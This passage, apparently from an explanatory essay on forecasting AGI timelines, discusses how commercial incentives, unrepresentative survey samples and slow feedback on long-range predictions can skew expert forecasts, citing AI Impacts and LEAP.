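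Companies that need investors have an interest in making AGI sound close. The Economist, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), suspected that some of the grandest claims were made "with at least one eye on marketing". Leaders of the main AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the LEAP panel did. Incentives can also favor skepticism, since an academic who works on a rival method has a reason to hope that language models will reach a limit. An incentive is a reason to check a forecast but doesn't show that it is wrong, because an interested person may also know things that outsiders don't, as Hassabis did about his company's work.

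Finally, the researchers who answer surveys may not be representative. Researchers who choose a career in AI are probably more hopeful about it than those who don't, and only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Grace and colleagues paid participants and said little about the topic in the invitation, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. They found no sign of a large bias, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. This suggests that people with strong views did not dominate the sample, but it also means that most respondents had not studied the question closely.

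Few of these mistakes would last if forecasters regularly found out how accurate they had been. Weather forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 1960 that machines would do all human work by 1980 had to wait twenty years. LEAP's short-term questions could shorten the wait, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to look at what its most accurate forecasters believe about other topics. This will help predict AGI only if people who are good at predicting next year's benchmark scores are also good at predicting events decades away, which nobody has yet been able to test.
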